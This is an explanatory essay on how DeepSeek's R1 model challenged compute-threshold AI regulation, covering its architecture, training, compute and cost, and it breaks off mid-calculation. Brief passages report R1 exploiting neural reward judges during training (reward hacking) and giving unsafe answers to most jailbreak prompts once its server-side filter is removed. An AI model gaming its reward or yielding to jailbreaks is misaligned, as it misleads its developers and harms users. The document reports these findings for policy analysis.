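# The DeepSeek-R1 release and the assumption that only a few companies can build frontier AI

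## What regulators assumed before 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American model of its kind, anyone could download it, and its reported training cost was a few million dollars. Many proposals for regulating the most capable AI place legal duties on the companies that train it, such as testing a model before release and publishing a safety plan. These duties work best if the companies are few, easy to identify and within the regulator's reach. Most proposals before 2025 relied on all three conditions being true, and R1 gave people a reason to doubt that they were.

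### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any model has reached at a given time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar definition from the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The definition is relative, so a model drops behind the frontier as better ones appear, even though it can still do everything it could before.

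Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training means running data through the structure and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its peak of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take a thousand such chips a year, and longer in practice, since chips rarely work at their peak. Heim and Koessler put the price of the chip time at roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. These estimates exclude staff and all computing other than the main training run.

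Regulators became interested in compute because of scaling laws, the observed tendency of a model's error on its training task to fall as a power law in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. Particular skills are harder to predict and sometimes appear suddenly. Lawmakers still found the link reliable enough to adopt compute thresholds, which are amounts of compute, measured in FLOP, above which a model or its developer has extra legal duties.

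After training a model, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with published, or open, weights, using far less hardware than was needed to train it.

### The four claims

The few-developers assumption is shorthand for four claims:

1. Only a few companies can build frontier models.
2. Training compute or spending identifies those companies in advance.
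3. The companies fall under the regulator's jurisdiction.
4. They keep control of a model after they release it.

No single document sets out all four assumptions in this form. Most of the reasoning comes from two long papers by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, and both present it with caveats.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for frontier developers. They wrote that the scheme "partly relies on an assumption" that highly capable models take large amounts of resources to develop. If millions of actors could build such models rather than a handful, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting people from dangerous uses. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counted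 "only tens of organizations" at the frontier. A regulator could keep track of either a handful of developers or several dozen. The chip supply chain was even more concentrated. TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, with machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

That supply chain also supported the second claim. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas a cluster of tens of thousands of chips draws dozens of megawatts and fills a building. Sastry and colleagues suggested that governments require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs. Anderljung and colleagues offered a possible legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $100 million or more in compute. Developers plan their runs carefully, so they and the regulator could know beforehand whether a model would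 cross the threshold, and anyone able to pay for such a run could also afford to comply.

Regulators' assumptions about jurisdiction received the least argument. Anderljung and colleagues wrote mainly with the United States in mind, and worried that companies might move to places with looser rules. They proposed applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, since companies want those customers. This assumes that the developer needs the market and that the government can keep a model out of it. A government could also withhold chips from a foreign company that it had no power to fine. The United States had used export controls since 2022 to limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China.

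Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to reassess models already in use, tighten safeguards and be able to withdraw a model at short notice. Their scheme required developers to keep control of a model after release, but they recognised that this is impossible once the weights are public, and they gave examples of how quickly control can be lost. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers on application, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 training LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model, to imitate ChatGPT. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Sastry and colleagues concluded that a law has to apply during development, because afterwards nobody can reliably find the computers running the copies.

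### From the papers to the statute book

Three legal instruments expressed this reasoning as compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares the instruments' terms and uses a database kept by the research group Epoch to count the models above each threshold at the end of 2024.

| Instrument | Compute line | Further test | Known models above the line | Position on 20 January 2025 |
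|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations | None | None | President Trump revoked it that day |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can also designate a model | About 20 | In force, with duties for general-purpose models to start that summer |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | None | Governor Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024 |

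The American order required companies to tell the government about current or planned training above the threshold, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of tests in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The threshold was provisional, and the Commerce Department was to define a better one. The order was revoked after less than fifteen months, on the day R1 was released. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms the revocation date.

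The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office cannot evaluate every general-purpose model. Caputo thought regulators had probably "implicitly relied on there being a few leading companies" that they could monitor individually.

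SB 1047 also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to further train a model already above the bill's threshold. A May 2024 draft would also have covered later models that could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators removed that provision, which was the part of the bill best suited to covering an efficient newcomer. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether a law should be based on cost and computation at all, or on a system's actual risks.

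### Warnings before R1

Pilz, Heim and Brown had already explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why a fixed threshold would become outdated. They model performance as *p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)), where *i* is the money a developer spends on chip time, *f_h* converts that money into a number of operations, and *f_a* converts the operations into performance. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. A given level of performance therefore requires less money, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance, which helps the biggest spenders too (the performance effect).

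In their illustration, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor can train models with capabilities well beyond X.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the cost of matching a given capability could fall. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed result about every nine months, and the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. If language-model algorithms improved at the same pace, which is a guess, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after two and a half years, and its cost would fall from $70 million to about $3 million. Over the same period, a leading developer whose training compute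 grew fourfold a year, the trend since 2010, would be using 32 times as much compute, and each operation would achieve as much as ten had before.

Pilz and colleagues thought that leading developers might pull further ahead in practice, since they were raising their spending and no longer publishing their best methods. They also thought the gap could close where extra performance stops being useful, or when a leader publishes its weights and so gives the model to people who could not have trained it. They concluded that overseeing the largest investors would deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

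How long frontier AI remains limited to a few companies depends partly on what "frontier" means. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by whether they could be dangerous, though some of the co-authors preferred to define them by whether they advance the state of the art. The group of developers can stay small indefinitely under the state-of-the-art definition, but it grows every year under the one based on danger, because a capability that is dangerous when a leading company develops it may be just as dangerous when a follower develops it two years later. The case for regulating only a few companies is much stronger if society can use the time before followers catch up to prepare its defences.

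Hooker (2024), a computer scientist who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, criticized the thresholds themselves in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had come with a published justification. Better data, distillation and letting a model reason step by step before it answers can all raise performance while adding little or nothing to the training compute count. The rules also left unclear how to count compute for a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each input. Hooker proposed a threshold that would change with each year's models, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

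Some of this evidence is weak, including Hooker's observation that Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Parameter count is not training compute, and a small model trained on far more data can make up much of the difference. The point about methods outside the main training run is harder to answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and similar reuse can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. With a tenfold saving, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 10^25, which is well under the American threshold and right at the European one.

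Heim and Koessler replied that a threshold need only be a first filter. Compute is loosely related to error, error to ability, and ability to risk, so they argued that the threshold should determine which developers must notify regulators and test their models, and that the test results should determine most further requirements. This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are crude, but it does not address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They advised counting only the main training run, since later stages usually added about 1% to the compute. That advice suited the models of 2024, but it would mislead regulators about a model that gained much of its ability in later training. The AI Act's recitals do count the later stages.

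Fixed compute thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, which could strain the regulators overseeing them.

### What would count against each claim

The claim that few companies can build frontier models would be in doubt if a growing number of developers matched the leaders' current models on far smaller budgets. A single newcomer would be consistent with the claim, which allows for "tens of organizations". So would a cheaper equivalent of last year's best model, because the access effect predicts that existing capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. The relevant measures are how many developers are close behind the leaders and how many months behind they are.

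A legal threshold for training compute fails to identify frontier models in advance if a model reaches frontier performance with less compute than the threshold. It also fails if a developer crosses the threshold and no regulator notices until the release, or if outsiders cannot establish afterwards how much compute the training used.

It is hard for a government to exercise jurisdiction over a frontier developer that has no offices or assets in the country and little need for its market, even if people there use the developer's model. The government can try to withhold chips or fall back on use restrictions, which are rules on who may buy, install or run a model.

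A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model, because it cannot recall the copies or restore safeguards that users have removed. The relevant evidence is therefore how close freely downloadable models come to the frontier, and how many months they trail closed models.

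## How DeepSeek built V3 and R1, December 2024 to January 2025

DeepSeek, a company backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, built R1 in two stages. It first trained a general-purpose language model, V3, and released it in December 2024. It then trained the same network to reason step by step before answering, and released the result as R1 in January 2025. The first stage took about 95% of the chip time.

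### V3, the base model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, a model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as a network with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and it means that processing a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters.

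Most layers of V3 contain 257 small networks called experts. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token. The model scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token and uses only the top eight. The research group Epoch AI calculated from the published dimensions that these selectable experts hold about 653 billion parameters across 58 layers. Since each token uses only one in 32 of them, they account for about 20 billion of the active parameters. The shared experts, the attention layers and a few smaller parts make up the other 17 billion.

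Training such a model can go wrong if a few experts receive most of the tokens, because the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which reduces performance somewhat. DeepSeek relied mainly on a bias for each expert, which affected whether the model selected that expert but not how much its output counted. After every training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

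V3 also saves memory when generating text. Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier tokens, normally requires storing two long lists of numbers, the keys and values, for each of those tokens. V3 stores a much shorter compressed version and computes the keys and values from it, which takes more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes about as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the text reaches 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

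DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory and chips process them faster, but they are less precise. DeepSeek described V3 as the first demonstration that the method works for a model of this size. The company had already used the expert layout and compressed attention in V2 earlier in 2024.

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, so the run lasted about 55 days. Epoch AI calculated that the chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical peak. The main difficulty was moving data, since every token has to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts are on other chips. Just sending the tokens out over the slower of the cluster's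 two networks would have taken 11 days, and all the traffic together could have taken longer than the run itself. DeepSeek reduced the delay by computing and communicating at the same time, and by routing tokens to experts on neighbouring chips.

### Reinforcement learning and R1-Zero

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek applied this to the pre-trained V3 without first training it on worked solutions. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero.

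The model earned a reward for a mathematics answer that matched the known solution, or for code that passed a set of tests. It earned a further reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, ahead of the answer. The scoring rules did not cover how it should reason. Guo and colleagues chose not to have a second neural network score the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

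DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares answers to the same question with one another. The model writes a group of 16 answers, and answer *i* receives a reward *r_i*. The algorithm then calculates the answer's advantage:

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. If 12 of the 16 were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only about +0.6, and each wrong one about −1.7. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the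 comparison.

Training then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the algorithm caps how much any one answer can contribute to a step and penalises the model for diverging too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The standard alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need. In a comparison on a smaller model, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was mainly that it needed fewer computing resources and was easier to use.

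R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The share of problems it solved in a single attempt on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one, it reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The model had started to check its work and try other approaches, though no one had trained it on examples of doing so.

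The method needs a good starting model. If a model almost never solves a problem, nearly every group of answers scores zero and there is nothing to reinforce. Epoch AI therefore thought that most of the difficulty had been in building a strong, cheap base model. V3's pre-training data also included a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it contained many examples of reasoning.

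### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. It was also poor at tasks without a checkable solution, such as writing. DeepSeek dealt with these problems in four further stages:

1. The researchers collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a clearer style, and trained the pre-trained V3 to imitate them.
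2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced performance.
3. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained the pre-trained V3 afresh on the whole set.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Two other neural networks judged these qualities, and DeepSeek used the judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them if training went on longer.

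Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the answers a model gives to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1's later training stages made it barely better than R1-Zero at the AIME problems, but much better at general requests and programming. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, rose from 50.0% to 65.9%.

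DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models by training them on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. These models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and were built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 63.6% for o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. Distillation worked much better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size, which solved only 47.0%.

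Distillation also took little computing. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, so three passes through them with a 32-billion-parameter model take roughly 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a four-thousandth of the EU's threshold. That excludes the computing Alibaba had already used for pre-training. The smallest models gained a narrower range of skills. The 1.5-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%, but trailed it on graduate-level science questions, 33.8% to 49.9%.

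### R1 beside o1

The best reasoning model on sale when R1 appeared was OpenAI's o1, in a version dated 17 December 2024. DeepSeek compared the two on 11 measures, and o1 was ahead on six. These are the main results from Guo and colleagues:

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
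| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was still somewhat better overall, since companies tend to publish the tests that suit them. Later results on the 2025 AIME, whose problems did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1, support this. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 can still fairly be described as close to the best American model in mathematics and programming, though it was further behind in factual knowledge.

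The release terms differed much more. DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell copies, and expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. OpenAI kept o1's weights to itself. Developers could also pay to use R1 on DeepSeek's servers. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* reported that a million output tokens cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this 27-fold difference to OpenAI's profit margin, and thought DeepSeek was charging little more than its costs. The prices are therefore weak evidence of how efficiently either company trained its model.

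Releasing open weights also meant releasing R1 without some of DeepSeek's safeguards, which run on the company's own servers. Its chat service checks conversations for suspicious keywords and uses V3 to review the ones it flags. Guo and colleagues tested R1 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. R1 gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of them with this filter and to 85.9% without it. The figure for o1 was 12.1%. DeepSeek could only recommend that other companies build a similar filter.

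### How much compute V3 and R1 took

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the weight. For V3, this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and a thirtieth of the 10^26 in the revoked American order and California's vetoed bill.

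The result depends heavily on which parameters one counts. With all 671 billion, the same formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. Hooker had pointed out before R1 that the rules did not make clear which parameters to count for mixture-of-experts models. The lower number is the right one for a law that counts operations, because experts the model does not select perform no operations.

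Two rough checks support the estimate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) uses a more detailed formula based on the network's dimensions and arrives at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware also limits the possible total. At the peak speed that Epoch AI assumed, 2,048 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 55 days. They would have had to run at more than two-thirds of that speed to cross the EU threshold, about three times the efficiency Epoch calculated. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figures for the size of the cluster or the amount of data, and a regulator in Brussels or Washington would have had to rely on them too.

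The reasoning stages that turned V3 into a rival of o1 added little to the training compute. Guo and colleagues report 147,000 chip-hours for all of them, against 2.79 million for V3. The share is even smaller in operations, the quantity that the laws measured. Shortly after the release, Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero, but it had to guess that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. DeepSeek later published the real numbers, 32 and 16, which means 128 times fewer answers. With these, Epoch's formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of V3's pre-training. The average answer may have been longer than the 4,000 tokens Epoch assumed, but even several times as many tokens would hardly change the total.

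### Did R1 discredit compute thresholds?

Critics soon used the comparison with the legal thresholds to argue against them. Within a month of R1's release, Attardi (2025), in *DeepSeek fa sballare l'AI Act*, a post to an Italian mailing list, called V3 a heavy blow to the EU's law. Attardi compared writing a fixed number of operations into a statute to setting the speed of light by law. In May, van der Geest (2025) argued in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, written for the human rights organization ARTICLE 19, that R1 had undermined the idea that compute indicates a model's potential impact. Van der Geest added that developers might now design models to stay just below a threshold. The legal article *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warned that more efficient designs might make definitions based on FLOP unsustainable.

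Van der Geest's stronger argument is about capability, and R1 supports it, having come very close to the frontier with a third of the EU's threshold. R1 is not evidence for the other argument, that simple systems can do great harm. The Dutch tax agency, for example, used a basic risk-scoring algorithm that wrongly marked families, many of them poor or from minorities, as likely benefit cheats. Some were driven to ruin or suicide. That is a good reason to regulate how governments use algorithms, but it was equally true before R1, and the thresholds were never meant to catch such systems.

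Defenders of thresholds replied that more compute still produces better models. Press found that his formula, developed for standard models, predicted 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. He concluded that V3 "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws". The match is good evidence that DeepSeek's account of its training is plausible. But the formula predicts how many chip-hours a model takes to train and, as Press notes, has no direct bearing on how well it performs, so the match does not settle the argument.

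Epoch AI compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributed the difference to V3's better algorithms, and possibly better data. With the same methods, a larger run should still beat a smaller one, so the scaling laws still hold. But R1 was an unusually visible example of a problem Pilz and colleagues had described: better methods make a fixed threshold outdated.

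Moving the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, told the legal news service Out-Law that many models were probably already above 10^25, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach the frontier with less. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* noted that the number of models above the threshold was a reason to raise it, and DeepSeek's efficiency was a reason to lower it. A threshold low enough to include V3 would also have included Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, and probably many others. Regnier suggested adjusting the threshold over time and adding tests of what models can do. Van der Geest proposed much the same, along with assessing real-world effects and tying the threshold to the best models of the day.

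The Commission's research service also asked outside experts for advice. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) still considered compute the best measure available before a model is finished. They recommended using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly. This would keep the regulator's work manageable, but it would not have included R1. About 20 known models were already above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, so V3 would have fallen outside the top 20 by compute, even though R1 belonged near the top by ability. Only a capability test could have put R1 on the list, and regulators can't run one until the model exists, so they would lose the early warning that made compute attractive.

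Erben and colleagues also proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. This closes a gap in principle, but it would have made almost no difference for R1. It will matter more if developers use more computation for reasoning training than DeepSeek did.

A larger gap is the computation a model uses after training. R1 writes out its reasoning each time it answers, and writes more for harder problems. On a set of 2024 competition problems, it used 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, used 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. At two operations per active parameter per token, R1 uses about 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP on such a problem, excluding attention. It would have to solve around five billion of them to match the compute of V3's pre-training. No single user comes near a legal threshold,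 and the computation happens on whatever machines people choose to run the model on.

Caputo argued that the EU's phrase about cumulative compute "used for training" would have to be read very broadly to cover this. He saw two possible outcomes. If pre-training stopped producing large gains, many companies might reach about the same level, and regulators would have far more developers to watch. If computation at the time of use became the new way to improve models, the companies with the most chips would keep their lead, and regulators could keep watching them. R1 is consistent with both outcomes, since it came from a smaller company that was catching up and it performed better the more computation it used.

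Extra computation helped some models more than others. When researchers gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took its most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1's rose from 79.8% to 86.7%. Reasoning training took little compute, but it gave R1 an ability that users could increase by running the model for longer. A threshold based on training compute measures neither the importance of that training nor the running time.

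## What the reported training cost counted, and the dispute over it

DeepSeek published a training cost of about $5.6 million for V3 in December 2024 but gave none for R1 until September 2025. In the meantime, many people used the V3 figure as the cost of R1, and some took it for everything DeepSeek had spent. If that sum were enough to reach the frontier, thousands of companies could afford to try, and the claim that only a few can build frontier models would be wrong.

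### The $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the chip time for each part of V3's training and prices every hour at $2:

| Part of the training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Context extension is further training on longer texts, and it raised the amount V3 could read at once to about 128,000 tokens. Post-training turned the text predictor into a chat assistant.

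The hours fit the size of the cluster, since 2,048 chips running for 55 days make 2.7 million chip-hours. The price is an assumption about what an H800 would cost to rent, and DeepSeek did not report what it had paid for chips, power or buildings. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allows for rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour in its estimates of what other Chinese models cost. At those rents, V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

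This is a final-run cost, the price of chip time for the run that produced the released model. DeepSeek noted right after the total that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see whether it helps. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists salaries, buying and labelling data, and failed runs as excluded. DeepSeek reports that it never had to restart the final run from an earlier saved copy, so any failed runs came before it.

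During post-training, DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning with examples from an early model in the R1 series. The table probably also omits the cost of training that model, since it lists only 5,000 hours for post-training and R1-Zero alone took about 101,000.

### How V3's cost became R1's

The paper that DeepSeek released with R1 in January gave neither a training cost nor the hardware used, so commentators cited V3's cost figure instead. Epoch AI noted at the time that public discussion of R1 often confused pre-training with the reinforcement learning that came after it.

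According to numbers DeepSeek published later, the borrowed figure understated the cost of R1's chip time by only about 5%. The more serious mistake was comparing that figure with the billions of dollars that American companies spend on all their research, staff and computing.

The stock market reacted on Monday 27 January, a week after the release. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its value by roughly $600 billion. Fortune (2025) also reported falls of more than 19% for the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% for TSMC's American-listed shares and nearly 8% for ASML. Nvidia had gained almost $3 trillion in value over the previous three years, largely because investors expected AI companies to keep buying more chips. A frontier model trained on 2,048 chips for under $6 million seemed to threaten those sales.

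Whether cheaper training reduces demand for chips depends on what developers do with the savings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published that week. He argued that better models are so valuable that developers spend any savings on training still better ones. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips were rising, the opposite of what one would expect if demand were about to collapse.

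The fall is poor evidence of what DeepSeek spent. Anyone could have read the cost of V3, along with the caveat, a month earlier.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

Some critics thought the reported cost was false. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, agreed that R1 could compete with the best American models. But he told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips and could not talk about them because of American export controls. Fortune (2025) reported his remark on the day of the market fall, along with doubts from several other experts.

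heise online's *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site, suggested that Wang's number came from a misunderstanding. The H100 belongs to a generation of Nvidia chips called Hopper, which also includes two versions for the Chinese market, the H800 and the much less powerful H20. SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 Hopper chips of all three kinds. Amodei had also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, and corrected himself in his essay.

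The estimate comes from *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for SemiAnalysis. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. According to heise online's account of their analysis, there were also 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, for a total of 60,000 GPUs. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. They were also confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, a minimum that is consistent with the $1.6 billion estimate.

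The figures come from the firm's own model of the chip market, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. They also cover more than AI research, because DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for experiments and training. The estimate does not show how much of the $1.6 billion went towards V3 and R1.

A large stock of chips also does not contradict the reported final run. V3's cluster amounted to about 4% of the 50,000 Hopper chips, and a company can own many thousands of chips while training one model on 2,048 of them. Patel and colleagues did not claim that DeepSeek had invented its chip-hours, but they objected to treating the cost of the final run as the cost of the model. They compared this to quoting the price of one component as the price of a whole product. V3's compressed attention, for example,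 had taken a team several months to develop, and the experiments had also used chip time.

Their estimate of $1.6 billion for 60,000 chips works out to roughly $27,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that average, buying a cluster the size of V3's would cost around $55 million, about ten times the rent for the final run. The buyer could use the cluster again for the next model.

### Whether the final run could have been so cheap

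Epoch AI checked the figure against V3's design, found it plausible and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. The cost of pre-training depends mainly on how many parameters are active for each token, how many tokens are used and how efficiently the chips run. Epoch considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size. It thought the reported chip time was, if anything, high for such a design, because the chips had run at only about 23% of their peak.

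Anyone who downloads V3 can count its parameters, but as Amodei noted, nobody outside DeepSeek can verify how many tokens it was trained on. If the reported cost is false, then, the most likely reason is a false token count. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the final run would have cost about $11 million. A $100 million run would have required around 280 trillion tokens, almost 19 times the reported number. The true cost could therefore be somewhat higher than $5.6 million, but it is very unlikely to be many times higher.

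Epoch said its numbers also left out experiments, staff and overheads. Its position is therefore compatible with that of Patel and colleagues: the final run was cheap, but DeepSeek spent far more to be able to do it.

### V3 on a curve of falling costs

Amodei accepted the $5.6 million for the sake of argument and asked whether it was surprising. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year, through better algorithms, more efficient use of hardware and better chips. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". Amodei judged V3 to be somewhat worse, by an amount equivalent to a factor of two in training cost. Together these give:

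4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

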